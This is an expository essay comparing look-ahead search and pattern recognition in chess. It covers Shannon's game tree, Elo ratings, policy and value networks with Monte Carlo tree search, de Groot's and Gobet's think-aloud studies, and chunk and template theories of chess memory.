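# Chess expertise and dual-process theory as models of amortized search

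## Search, recognition and amortization in chess

A chess player can look for a good move by calculating, which means imagining moves and the opponent's replies and judging the resulting positions. The player can also recognize something familiar in the position and know from experience what tends to work there. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s over which of these abilities makes someone a master. Computer scientists later arrived at the same distinction. Their early chess programs relied on calculation. More recently, they have trained neural networks that pick strong moves without this kind of calculation, and some have described these networks with the psychologists' term "intuition".

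### The tree of moves

A ply is one move by one side, and a full chess move is two plies, one by White and one by Black. Look-ahead search means choosing a move by generating possible sequences of legal moves and judging the positions they lead to. These positions form a tree that branches from the current position, and each position visited during the search is a node.

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, drew a tree small enough to check by hand. White has three legal moves and Black has three replies to each, so the tree has one starting position, three positions after one ply and nine after two, for a total of thirteen nodes. Each of the nine end positions receives an evaluation, a number that estimates how good the position is for White. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each White move is worth the lowest of the three numbers that can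 follow it. In Shannon's example those lowest numbers are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. That move and Black's best reply to it form the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides that the search has found.

Shannon proposed a formula for evaluating positions. It counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. If White has a rook against a knight, one more weak pawn than Black and four more legal moves, the evaluation is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0.4 = +1.9. Shannon offered the smaller weights as rough estimates and pointed out that the formula works only in quiet positions. When White captures a queen, the count jumps by nine even though Black may be about to recapture, so a search has to follow the exchange to its end before applying the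 formula.

In principle a search could do without estimates and follow every line to the end of the game, where the result is a plain win, loss or draw. Arithmetic rules this out. Shannon used figures from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had averaged the number of legal moves over many master games and found about 30, fairly constant until the game is nearly over. Thirty moves a turn give 900 lines after two plies, 27,000 after three and 810,000 after four. Six plies, only three full moves, give 729 million. For a game of 40 full moves Shannon rounded the 900 up to 1,000 and arrived at 10<sup>120</sup> lines. He reckoned that a machine examining one line every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. (Dividing it out gives something nearer 10<sup>106</sup>, which hardly helps.)

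Human and machine players both have to prune the game tree. One way is to stop the search early and evaluate the position reached. The other is to consider only some of the legal moves at each node. A player who considers three moves a turn instead of thirty has 81 lines to examine after four plies, rather than 810,000. But a player who leaves out the right move will not find it by calculating more deeply. Much of the argument about chess skill is about how players choose which moves to consider.

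### Ratings and titles

Studies of chess players have a fairly exact measure of skill, which most research on expertise lacks. The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, measures playing strength from game results. A win counts as one point and a draw as half, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their average scores against each other. In the conversion table of the International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023), the stronger player's expected score per game is 0.64 for a gap of 100 rating points, 0.76 for 200 and 0.92 for 400. After a game, each player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. An established adult player rated below 2400 who beats someone rated 200 points higher gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points, and would lose about 5 for a defeat.

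A chess rating measures strength only relative to the pool of opponents, so comparing a machine's rating from one pool with a person's from another can mislead by hundreds of points. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had one of their networks play fast games on Lichess, an online chess site. It reached a rating of 2895 against human players and 2299 against other programs.

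Studies, especially older ones, often report a title or class instead of an exact rating. Under FIDE's title regulations (2024), the highest titles also require norms, which are tournament results at a set level. A grandmaster norm requires a performance rating of at least 2600 against opponents who average at least 2380, and a player's norms together must cover at least 27 games. The United States has its own labels, on a rating scale that generally runs 50 to 100 points above FIDE's.

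| Label | Rating | Also required |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster (FIDE) | 2500 | norms |
| International Master (FIDE) | 2400 | norms |
| FIDE Master | 2300 | 30 rated games |
| Candidate Master (FIDE) | 2200 | 30 rated games |
| Master (US) | 2200 and above | |
| Expert (US) | 2000–2199 | |
| Class A player (US) | 1800–1999 | |
| Class B player (US) | 1600–1799 | |

Lower classes follow in steps of 200 points. In the American scheme, "expert" is the level just below master, but psychologists use the word for anyone highly skilled. The labels attached to de Groot's players are looser than later ones because he did his work in the 1940s, before FIDE introduced the grandmaster title in 1950 and adopted the Elo system in 1970.

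### Networks and Monte Carlo tree search

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them so that the network's outputs come close to given targets. A policy network maps a position to a probability for each legal move; for Shannon's three White moves, the output might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A value network maps a position to an estimate of the result. It serves the same purpose as Shannon's formula, but its weights come from training rather than a programmer's judgement. A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, with no outside search. In the chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues, a forward pass takes the same amount of computation for easy and hard positions.

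A policy network produces a move in a single pass. A value network only scores positions, so a program that relies on it alone has to apply it to every position reachable in one ply, about thirty passes, and choose the one that is worst for the opponent. Ruoss and colleagues call this "searchless" play, but strictly it is a one-ply search, so a result labelled "network only" may still involve some search.

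Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is the search that programmers most often combine with such networks. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, set out the basic procedure, which builds the tree through repeated simulations:

1. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree, favouring moves that have scored well so far and moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried.
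2. When it reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position as a new node and estimates its worth. In the plainest version it does so by playing random moves to the end of the game.
3. The result passes back up the path and updates the average score and the number of visits at every node along it.

The tree grows unevenly, deep along promising lines and shallow elsewhere. When the simulations are finished, the program plays the move with the most visits. The policy network's probabilities guide the early simulations towards plausible moves, which narrows the tree. The value network's estimates replace or supplement the random games, so the search does not need to go as deep.

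The policy networks of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero play well without search, but a modest search makes them much stronger. AlphaZero is DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, and Leela is an open project built on the same ideas. In a 2024 tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's policy network alone rated 2292, and the full program with 400 simulations a move rated 2858. For AlphaZero the figures were 1777 and 2470. On FIDE's table, Leela's gap of 566 points corresponds to an expected score of 98 per cent for the version that searches.

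Much of the computation in search can also be done before the game begins. Amortized search means running many searches in advance and training a fast function to approximate their results, which spreads the computation over many later uses. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish 16, at the time the strongest chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in the positions of ten million games. They then trained networks to predict the resulting 15.3 billion evaluations, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing on a single processor to produce. A trained network can estimate the value of a new position without running the search again. Chess has roughly 10<sup>43</sup> positions by Shannon's count, and nearly every game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data. The network therefore has to generalize rather than look up stored answers, and it loses some of Stockfish's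 accuracy as a result.

### Two claims about intuition

The best-known argument that chess masters choose their moves mainly by recognition is Chase and Simon's *Perception in Chess* (1973). It cites de Groot's finding that masters search through about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer. Masters considered the right moves, whereas weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad ones. Chase and Simon attributed this difference to perception. They argued that years of practice turn slow, conscious deduction into "fast, unconscious perceptual processing", and that a master who speaks of "seeing" the right move is describing the process accurately.

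A later paper in the same tradition, *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996), explains how recognition could produce a move. A familiar pattern gives the player access to information stored with it in memory, for example that an open file (a column with no pawns on it) is a good place for a rook. The same kind of memory helps the player evaluate the positions where a line of calculation stops. So the claim leaves room for search, and the dispute is about the word "mainly". Even if masters and weaker players searched equally far, that would show only that the difference between them has another source. Both might still play much worse without search, so experiments that take away thinking time matter as much as those that count the moves a player considers.

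Anthony and colleagues made the other claim, which concerns machines, when they introduced expert iteration. This method trains a network on the results of tree search, then uses the network to guide further searches. They drew on dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. On their analogy, a trained policy network is like a master's intuition, and tree search is like calculation. They extended the analogy to learning, suggesting that repeated deep study improves a person's intuitions, which then improve their analysis. Their experiments used the board game Hex, so applying the analogy to chess masters is an inference, although AlphaZero and Leela combine a network with search in much the same way.

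Both claims depend on what "intuition" means, and the word covers at least three properties: speed, the lack of conscious steps, and the absence of look-ahead. Anthony and colleagues describe human intuition as "fast, unconscious and automatic", but they liken a network to it because the network selects moves "with no lookahead". These properties don't always occur together. Stockfish, given 50 milliseconds per legal move, chooses a move in about a second and a half, faster than most people could take in the position, and it does so entirely by search. A beginner who adds up the pieces with Shannon's weights is slow and conscious of every step, but doesn't look ahead.

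Cases between search and recognition are harder to classify. Chase and Simon thought that a master's perception of the board was too rapid for the player to describe and probably closed to introspection. If that is right, a player who reports simply seeing the move may still have run through a short sequence of moves without noticing. Similarly, a network's computation may involve future moves even though a forward pass is fast and no outside program generates continuations while it runs. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues passes each position through 16 layers, and training could in principle lead some layers to represent later moves and others to use those representations to choose the present move.

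## Thinking-aloud studies: how far masters search

The claim that masters search no further than weaker players goes back to one experiment, in which de Groot asked chess players to choose a move while saying aloud everything they were thinking. He held the sessions between 1938 and 1943, when he was a psychology student in Amsterdam and an international player. He describes them in *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), a revised translation of his 1946 Dutch thesis that first came out in English in 1965. He had expected masters to choose better moves and calculate deeper. They did choose better moves, but he found no sign that they calculated deeper.

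### De Groot's players and position A

Six of de Groot's subjects were grandmasters, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. The others were four Dutch masters, two Dutch women's champions, five strong Amsterdam players he considered roughly equal to American experts, and five weaker club players. He tested some of the grandmasters at a tournament in the Netherlands in 1938 and others in 1939 aboard the ships that took the chess teams to Buenos Aires and back.

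The player turned away while de Groot set up a position from a real tournament game, then sat down at the board and tried to find a move as if the game were his own. De Groot asked him to voice every thought, including unsuccessful tries. He sat opposite, took notes by hand, and reminded the player to speak whenever he fell silent for long. A session ended only when the player made a move on the board, because several players announced a choice and then went on thinking.

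Most of the evidence comes from position A, which nineteen players saw. White is to move and has 56 legal moves. The best one exchanges White's attacking bishop for a knight on d5, in the centre. If Black recaptures with a knight or a bishop, White wins material. Black therefore has to recapture with a pawn, which blocks his bishop and leaves his other knight unable to move safely. A full proof that White wins is long, but these short lines were enough for the grandmasters. According to de Groot, most of the weaker players had more trouble considering the exchange at all than calculating far enough, because it gives up a bishop that looks strong, and many never mentioned it.

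De Groot compared the protocols (written records of what people say while thinking) by reducing each one to a sequence of starts. A start is a fresh attempt to analyse a base move. One club player's sequence in position A was c, c, c, f, l, c, e, f, e, e, where each letter stands for a base move. The player made ten starts on four different moves. Three of the starts went straight back to the move just examined, and three more returned to a move after the player had looked at something else. De Groot also counted the moves that a player mentioned at any depth, measured the longest line in plies, noted the time and rated the move chosen.

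Across 46 protocols from several positions, players made about nine starts on four or five different base moves, so nearly half the starts returned to a move they had already examined. De Groot called this habit progressive deepening. A player looks briefly at a move, turns to others, and comes back to the first with a better idea of what to look for. Some weaker players seldom did this. One of the women's champions spent 28 minutes on position A, examined nine base moves, and never returned to one she had left.

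De Groot gave detailed figures for only ten people, five grandmasters and five experts. Four of the grandmasters chose the winning exchange, and none of the experts did. The grandmasters also decided sooner, after 9.6 minutes on average against 12.8, and took less time to orient themselves before they began to analyse. The two groups searched almost the same amount. The longest line averaged 6.8 plies for grandmasters and 6.6 for experts, and grandmasters mentioned 35.0 moves on average against 30.8 for experts. De Groot concluded that nobody could tell a grandmaster's protocol from an expert's by such counts alone. He attributed the difference in skill to experience, which lets a grandmaster see quickly what a position is about, and then tested that idea with a memory experiment.

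There is little evidence from players below grandmaster level. The psychologist Fernand Gobet later reexamined the published protocols for position A and, apart from those of the five experts, found only two usable protocols from masters and two from class players. The famous result therefore comes from comparing world-class players with strong club players, and it provides little evidence about how either group differs from an average player.

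### Holding's objection

The psychologist Dennis Holding argued in the 1980s and 1990s that stronger players do search deeper, and that de Groot had tested too few people to detect the difference. Herbert Simon, who had co-authored the recognition theory Holding was attacking, replied with Gobet in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (1998). They accepted that stronger players search slightly deeper on average, but rejected Holding's claim that these players also search wider.

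A rough calculation supports the complaint that de Groot's sample was too small. From his figures, Holding estimated the mean depth, the average length of the lines a player examines, at 5.4 plies for the grandmasters and 4.8 for the experts. Later studies of other players, described below, suggest that mean depth rises by 0.5 or 0.6 plies for every 200 rating points. Gobet puts the gap between de Groot's two groups at about 400 points, so the expected difference is a little over one ply. With five players in each group and as much individual variation as these protocols show, only a difference of about 1.6 plies or more would have been statistically significant, so de Groot was more likely to miss a difference of the expected size than to detect it. Retrospective ratings of the grandmasters at their peak suggest a gap nearer 550 points, but even that would have given him only about an even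 chance of detecting the difference.

De Groot's figures rule out the idea that grandmasters calculate two or three times as far ahead as experts before every move, at least in a position like this one. They can't show that grandmasters and experts search to the same depth.

### The Swiss replication

In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (1998), Gobet repeated the experiment with many more players, using data he had collected in 1986. He recruited 51 Swiss men and dropped three who already knew position A. The other 48 formed four groups of twelve, with average ratings of 2317, 2101, 1903 and 1699. They had up to 30 minutes to choose a move, and Gobet tape-recorded them.

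The session came at the end of another study, which had included a short computer lesson on positions with an isolated queen's pawn, a central pawn with no friendly pawns on the files beside it. Position A has such a pawn. Gobet thought the lesson was unlikely to have changed how the players thought, based on their comments afterwards, but de Groot's procedure did not include one.

One of Gobet's protocols illustrates the measures. An expert rated 2001 first considered capturing on f6 with his bishop, after which Black's bishop recaptures, White's knight goes to e4, and the black bishop retreats to g7 or e7. That line is four plies deep and contains five nodes, since the last ply has two versions. He decided that he could not make much progress there and moved on. Over 13 minutes he examined twelve lines and 52 nodes. The maximum depths of the twelve lines add up to 44 plies, for a mean of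 3.7, and the deepest line reached nine. He tried eight different base moves, but not the bishop's capture on d5, and finally advanced a pawn, a move that Gobet rated 1 on a scale from 0 to 5.

The averages for the four groups were as follows.

| Measure | Masters | Experts | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of move (0–5) | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Time in minutes | 11.3 | 14.9 | 18.5 | 16.7 |
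| Minutes before analysis began | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Nodes | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Nodes per minute | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Maximal depth in plies | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Mean depth in plies | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Different base moves | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |

Mean depth rose with skill, by about 0.6 plies for every 200 rating points. The trend was reliable across the whole sample, although only masters and class B players differed reliably from each other. Maximal depth did not differ reliably across skill levels. The deepest line in the study, 23 plies, came from a class A player, while no master went beyond 14. A master who can evaluate a position earlier in a line has no reason to continue. Gobet suggests that the class A player did not know when to stop because he could not judge the positions he was reaching, so he went on until he reached an endgame simple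 enough for him to understand.

The number of nodes did not differ reliably between groups either, but individual players varied widely. One master examined 177 nodes and one class A player only four. With so much variation, two groups of twelve would have to differ by more than 30 nodes for the difference to be distinguishable from chance, so the class B average of 33.9 may well reflect a real shortfall. The averages of the top three groups, which span some 400 rating points, are so close that a large difference among them seems unlikely.

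Masters considered 3.2 base moves on average, about half as many as class A players. They were also more likely to re-examine a move immediately, whereas class A players more often left a move and returned to it later. These results are evidence against Holding's idea that strong players search more widely. However, the number of base moves differed reliably only between masters and class A players, and de Groot's grandmasters had considered slightly more base moves than his experts (4.2 against 3.4).

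Gobet also tested how much of the stronger players' advantage in choosing moves remained after accounting for search. Rating alone accounted for 29.2 per cent of the variation in move quality. After he controlled for mean depth, maximal depth and the number of nodes, rating still accounted for 17.6 per cent. On these figures, about 60 per cent of the link between rating and move quality is not explained by how much the players searched.

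Gobet takes the remaining 17.6 per cent as a sign that other abilities matter, probably including pattern recognition, but he did not measure recognition separately. That figure includes everything that a rating reflects but the three counts miss, such as accurate evaluation and any search the players did not voice. Counts from one position are also a rough guide to a person's usual depth of search, so controlling for them removes only part of search's contribution. Mean depth by itself accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in move quality.

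### Other players and harder positions

The Swiss figure for depth agrees well with a 1981 study by Neil Charness, who found that mean depth rose by about 0.5 plies for every 200 rating points among players rated between 1284 and 2004. Charness used different positions from de Groot's and gave his players only ten minutes for each, so position A does not explain the agreement. But his best players were no stronger than experts. He proposed that depth might rise with skill up to some high level and then stay there, which would reconcile his result with de Groot's.

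Pertti Saariluoma's 1990 data suggest that search may even decline at the highest skill levels. Gobet reports that players had ten minutes to solve tactical positions, and that masters rated around 2200 searched most, averaging 52 nodes and a depth of 5.1 moves. An international master and a grandmaster averaged 23 nodes and 3.6 moves. (Depth here is in moves rather than plies, so these depths aren't directly comparable with the Swiss figures.) Drawing on template theory, Gobet proposes that players first learn which moves go with which patterns, which lets them search faster and deeper, and only later learn to evaluate those patterns reliably, which lets them stop sooner.

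A similar peak at master level appears in de Groot's data, where the two masters with usable protocols averaged 93 nodes and the five grandmasters averaged 35. But one of the masters was Nico Cortlever, whom de Groot describes as trying out more variations than others did. In position A, Cortlever considered eleven different base moves, the most of anyone in the study. In a group of two, one player's style can easily be mistaken for an effect of skill, and Saariluoma's strongest group was no larger.

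Differences between skill levels were much clearer when researchers made the task harder. In 2004 Campitelli and Gobet, in *Adaptive expert decision making*, gave players complex positions and found that depth of search, speed of search and the number of nodes all rose strongly with skill. Strong masters' values were far higher than in earlier studies, sometimes ten times as high. Gobet had suggested in 1998 that people might be limited to about eight nodes a minute, a rate that only two of his Swiss players exceeded. The later results suggest that this rate reflected the task rather than a limit of the mind. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that earlier research had "vastly underestimated" how far experts can search, and that skilled players search extensively or evaluate quickly as the position requires.

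Such findings come from small samples. In *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise*, Campitelli (2003) compared depth and speed of search in a thinking-aloud study of four players, and also compared their results with de Groot's for a different position, known as position C. Position C is more complex than position A. In the 1940s, de Groot's players made an average of 13.6 starts in position C and 8.4 in position A, although only five people saw position C and they were a different mix of players. None of the five found the correct continuation. The amount of search evidently depends on the position as well as the player, and psychologists drew most of their conclusions about depth from position A, which strong players found easy.

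In *Expertise in Complex Decision Making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011) used de Groot's method with a much stronger sample than the Swiss one. Six grandmasters, five international masters, six experts and five class A players each thought aloud about two positions. The titled players searched faster than the others, and both groups searched substantially faster than players in earlier studies. This agrees with the finding that strong players search faster in complex positions, and with the Swiss averages, though the difference in speed there was too small to be reliable. Connors and colleagues nevertheless interpreted their results as support for de Groot's overall conclusions and for theories based on pattern recognition. Faster search is not necessarily deeper, since a player can use the extra speed to look further or to decide sooner.

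### What a protocol leaves out

All these counts depend on what players said, and de Groot acknowledged that they left things out. Some steps never reach awareness, some thoughts pass too quickly for speech, and others are hard to put into words readily. Players also keep things back, for instance when they notice a mistake before saying it. De Groot therefore regarded what a protocol contains as fairly reliable, but didn't treat an omission as reliable evidence that the player hadn't had the thought. The task also slowed players down, because they had to name pieces and squares they would normally just picture.

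How much the protocols leave out varies by player. Euwe thought in an orderly way and said that speaking hardly disturbed him, and he mentioned 76 moves in position A. Salo Flohr, another grandmaster, found it very hard to put his thoughts into words and kept falling silent. His protocol contains 21 moves. Alekhine's contains 20, and de Groot considered it little more than a summary of what Alekhine must have thought. Some of the difference is due to time, since Euwe took 15 minutes and the other two took nine or ten. But it would be rash to conclude that Euwe searched nearly four times as much as Alekhine, because a node count depends on how fully a player talks as well as how far he looks.

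Gaps in think-aloud protocols probably hide more search in strong players than in weak ones. A familiar sequence of moves may run through a master's mind too fast to report, while a class B player has to work out each reply and can report it. If so, the protocols understate the effect of skill on search depth. They also cannot show whether a player who reports simply seeing a move has calculated without noticing.

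Differences in motivation pushed de Groot's results in the same direction. The grandmasters had no opponent to beat, and he noticed that they either could not or would not concentrate for more than five to ten minutes. But some of the weaker amateurs thought the session was an exam and looked for a hidden winning move.

Position A also gave players little reason to search deeper. Gobet notes that a player with enough knowledge to judge the final positions could establish White's decisive advantage without looking more than nine plies ahead in any line. A grandmaster able to calculate fifteen plies would have gained nothing by doing so. The position can therefore show how much strong players needed to search to choose a move, but not how much they are capable of searching.

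Between class B and master level, mean search depth rises by about half a ply for every 200 rating points, and the differences are much larger in complex positions, so the claim that masters do not search deeper is too strong. The trend among the strongest players is uncertain, because the evidence comes from a handful of people and some of it points to less search rather than more. De Groot was right that depth does not explain why the grandmasters found the exchange on d5 and the experts missed it. The experts' longest lines were as deep as the grandmasters', so they could search deeply enough to find the lines that justified the move.

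## Recall experiments: chunks and templates

De Groot tested whether experience explains grandmasters' skill with a memory task that required no choice of move. He showed each player a position from an unfamiliar master game for 2 to 15 seconds, removed it, and asked the player to rebuild it on another board. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) reports that de Groot's grandmaster placed 93 per cent of the pieces correctly after 2 to 5 seconds, while the weakest player, of about class A standard, barely reached 50 per cent. Recall after a few seconds thus distinguished strong players from weaker ones, whereas counts of moves and plies had hardly differed between grandmasters and experts.

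Later experimenters found a difference between strong and weak players at even shorter exposures. In 1973 Ellis showed players eight white pieces in common arrangements on a miniature board of 16 squares for 150 milliseconds. Class A players remembered 6.7 of the eight pieces on average, and players of class D or below remembered 4.5. In a later study that used a full board with 26 pieces, masters placed about 70 per cent correctly after one second and nearly 90 per cent after two. Nobody can work through variations in 150 milliseconds, so at least part of the difference must come from how players perceive the board.

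### Chase and Simon's two tasks

Chase and Simon wanted to identify the units a player perceives. They called these chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player has stored in long-term memory and recognizes as a whole. They filmed a master, a class A player and a beginner doing two tasks, using middlegames with 24 to 26 pieces, endgames with 12 to 15, and random positions made by shuffling the pieces of real ones.

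In the copying task, the player copied a position on their left onto an empty board in front of them, working as fast as possible and glancing at the position as often as necessary. Chase and Simon assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance. In the recall task, which was close to de Groot's, the player saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. With real positions, the player repeated this until the copy was perfect.

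Chase and Simon used the copying task to find the boundaries between chunks. Players seldom took more than two seconds between pieces placed after the same glance. When they looked back at the original before placing the next piece, the interval averaged 2.8 seconds for the master and 3.5 for the beginner. In the recall task, players could not look back at the original, so Chase and Simon treated any pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk.

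To check whether these pauses marked real boundaries, they recorded which of five relations each piece had to the one placed before it: one attacked the other, one defended the other, they stood on adjacent squares, they shared a colour, or they were of the same type. Of pairs picked at random from a board, 32 per cent have none of these relations. The figure was 3 per cent for pieces placed within a single glance, or less than two seconds apart in recall. It was 20 per cent after a new glance and 26 per cent after a long pause. Adjacent pawns that defend each other made up 18 per cent of the pairs placed in quick succession during recall, compared with 1.6 per cent by chance and 2.6 per cent after long pauses.

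The two tasks therefore give the same boundaries between groups. But all three players, including the beginner, grouped pieces by the same relations, even on random boards. These relations show how people group chess pieces in general rather than what a master has learned.

The master's advantage showed in the amount recalled. These are the average numbers of pieces placed correctly after the first five-second view.

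| Position | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlegame | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Endgame | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Random middlegame | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The master's score of 16 pieces was well below the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's best players managed. Chase and Simon blamed the positions they had used. Some came from the middle of an exchange, and the master complained that he could not make sense of those. When they tried nine new positions from a puzzle book, none in mid-exchange, the scores rose to 81, 49 and 33 per cent. The master recognized four of the nine, always within a second, but he recalled them only slightly better than the other five (83 per cent against 79), so remembering particular games doesn't explain his score.

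Masters remember chess positions well only when the positions resemble those in real games. The master's advantage disappeared on random boards, and this result made the experiment famous because it seemed to rule out the possibility that masters simply have better memories.

The chunk sizes fitted the explanation less well. Chase and Simon had reasoned that if a master recalls 20 pieces but can hold only about five chunks in short-term memory, each chunk must contain four or five pieces. In the middlegames, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. His later chunks were smaller, however, and his overall average was only 2.5. He also recalled more chunks than the others, 7.7 per position against 5.7 and 5.3, although Chase and Simon had expected the number to be the same for everyone. They suggested that he might organize chunks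 into larger groups, or that he was filling gaps from his general knowledge of where pieces tend to stand. De Groot had shown that a player who guesses by setting up the average master position gets more than 44 per cent of the pieces right.

### How a chunk could suggest a move

In the theory Chase and Simon built on these results, chunks have two roles. The first is to let a player hold more in short-term memory, which has room for about seven items. A player who recognizes a chunk needs to keep only a label for it in short-term memory, because the label gives access to the full pattern in long-term memory. On their account, a player takes about two seconds to recall a new chunk and a few tenths of a second to retrieve each further piece in it, which would explain the pauses.

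An invented position with 25 pieces shows how much chunking reduces the load on memory. White's king stands on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, with a knight on f3, and Black has the matching arrangement around a king on g8, so each side has a chunk of five pieces. White's pawns on a3, b2 and d4, with a knight on c3 and a bishop on e3, make a third chunk of five. Black's pawns on a7 and e6, with a knight on d5 and a bishop on e7, make a chunk of four. Each side also has a queen and two rooks working together, which adds two chunks of three. With room in memory for about seven items, a player who knows all six patterns can hold the whole board as six labels, while a player who knows none of them has to remember 25 separate pieces.

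Chunks also bring moves to mind. Each chunk can act as the condition of a rule such as "if this pattern is present, consider that move". For example, seeing an isolated pawn can prompt a player to consider putting a knight on the square in front of it. Recognition is fast because the player does not compare the board with every stored pattern. In the theory's computer models, a branching series of tests, such as which piece stands on a given square, leads to the matching chunk, and each test takes about ten milliseconds.

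The rules also apply to positions the player only imagines. As Gobet and Simon point out, Chase and Simon described a master who imagines a move, recognizes patterns in the resulting position, and gets an idea for the next move from them.

### Fifty thousand chunks

Psychologists often say that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. The figure is an estimate based on a computer program that Simon and Gilmartin wrote in 1973 to simulate the recall task. The program learned patterns of pieces. Given a new position, it recognized familiar patterns, stored pointers to them in a limited short-term memory, and rebuilt the position from the pointers. It recalled more than class A players but less than masters. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its scores that matching a grandmaster's recall would take 10,000 to 100,000 patterns. Simon and Chase remarked that a competent speaker of English knows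 a similar number of words, and that learning so many patterns would take at least ten years.

Estimates of the number of chunks vary widely because each added chunk improves recall less than the one before. A program learns the most common patterns first, so the patterns it learns later turn up less often. In *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) trained a program on positions from grandmaster games until it had 70,000 chunks, and found that its recall rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks. Going from 1,000 chunks to 10,000 therefore improves recall by as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000, and a small error in the recall score to be matched produces a large error in the estimated number of chunks.

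Holding thought that 2,500 chunks might be enough. He argued that a castled king behind three pawns is the same pattern whether it is white or black, and that a group of pieces keeps its meaning when it shifts along the board. If players store patterns in this general form, a single chunk can replace several that differ only in color or location.

Gobet and Simon tested whether chess players store only the relations between pieces by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. A mirror image preserves every attack and defence but moves the pieces to different squares, so players who store only relations should recall it equally well. Reflecting the board from left to right reduced recall from 77 to 63 per cent for masters, from 50 to 39 for experts and from 35 to 28 for class A players. The average loss was 10.3 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for Gobet and Simon's program,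 which stored every pattern with its exact squares. Swapping White's and Black's sides of the board made little difference to the players' recall or the program's.

This is good evidence that players remember where a pattern stands on the board, and it removes Holding's main reason for a lower number. It is weaker evidence for 50,000 chunks, because that estimate still depends on how large chunks are and how many short-term memory can hold. Later experiments changed both figures.

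### Three corrections

The first correction is that stronger players recall even random positions slightly better. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments in which players saw random boards for 3 to 10 seconds. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them, which would happen by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which had only one player at each level. Few of the other experiments had found a statistically significant difference, because both the effect and the samples were small. A player rated 400 points higher recalls about one more piece from a random board and about five more from a position from a real game.

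Masters' small advantage in recalling random positions fits chunking theory better than no advantage would. Shuffled pieces sometimes form a familiar pattern by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will notice more of them. Gobet and Simon's program also recalled random positions slightly better as its store of chunks grew. The two researchers considered whether masters merely guess more often, but masters tended to put fewer pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did. Masters might also understand the board's geometry better, and recall scores don't distinguish that effect from the effect of chunks.

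A more serious problem for the theory is that interruptions reduce recall only slightly. In 1976 Charness had players wait 30 seconds between seeing a position and rebuilding it, and in some conditions gave them another task during the wait. Recall fell by only 6 to 8 per cent. Even looking for the best move in a different position did no significant harm. The same year, Frey and Adesman showed players two positions for eight seconds each and had them count backwards aloud for up to half a minute. The players then rebuilt one of the two positions. They hadn't known which one it would be, yet they recalled only slightly less than usual.

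According to the chunking theory, learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds. A five-second view is too short for that, so the player should have only a few labels in short-term memory, and a demanding task should push them out. The results suggest instead that players move information into long-term memory within seconds. Holding pressed this objection, and Gobet and Simon conceded it in their reply.

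They also conceded his complaint that Chase and Simon's chunks were too small to explain why masters describe positions in such broad terms. The chunks may have seemed small partly because of the equipment. A player rebuilding a position with real pieces picks up a handful at a time and must pause to fetch more, even mid-chunk. Gobet and Clarkson's *Chunks in expert memory* tested this by having the same 12 players use both a physical board and a computer display, where they placed pieces one at a time with a mouse. Four were masters, four class B players and four novices who knew the rules.

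The display made no difference to how much the players recalled: 70 per cent for masters, 45 for class B players and 17 for novices. But it did change the apparent chunks. The masters' largest chunk averaged 7.5 pieces on the physical board and 14.8 on the computer. Masters recalled 4.5 chunks of two or more pieces on the physical board and class B players recalled 4.8, while players at every level recalled fewer than three on the computer. Equal recall with different chunk counts would be expected if players had the same groups in memory but split them up when placing pieces by hand.

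The two-second rule may also make the opposite error and overestimate chunk size. It counts pieces placed without a pause as one chunk, so a master who retrieves two chunks in quick succession will seem to have one large one. Gobet and Clarkson accept that players may join smaller chunks as they rebuild the position. The study had four players per group, so the figure of 15 pieces is also less certain than the finding that masters' chunks are much larger than Chase and Simon thought.

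### Templates

Gobet and Simon revised the theory to meet these objections. In template theory, a chunk that a player sees very often develops into a template, which has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and slots for details that vary. A master might have one for the positions that usually arise from a particular opening. Creating a new chunk still takes about eight seconds, but filling a slot in an existing template takes about one second or less. The theory also lowers the assumed capacity of visual short-term memory from seven items to three.

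In the 25-piece position above, the 11 pawns and two kings could form the core of a template. The other 12 pieces would fill four slots, with three pieces in each: White's knights and bishop, Black's knights and bishop, White's queen and rooks, and Black's queen and rooks. A master who recognized the type of position and filled the slots could remember the whole board as one item, with room for two more.

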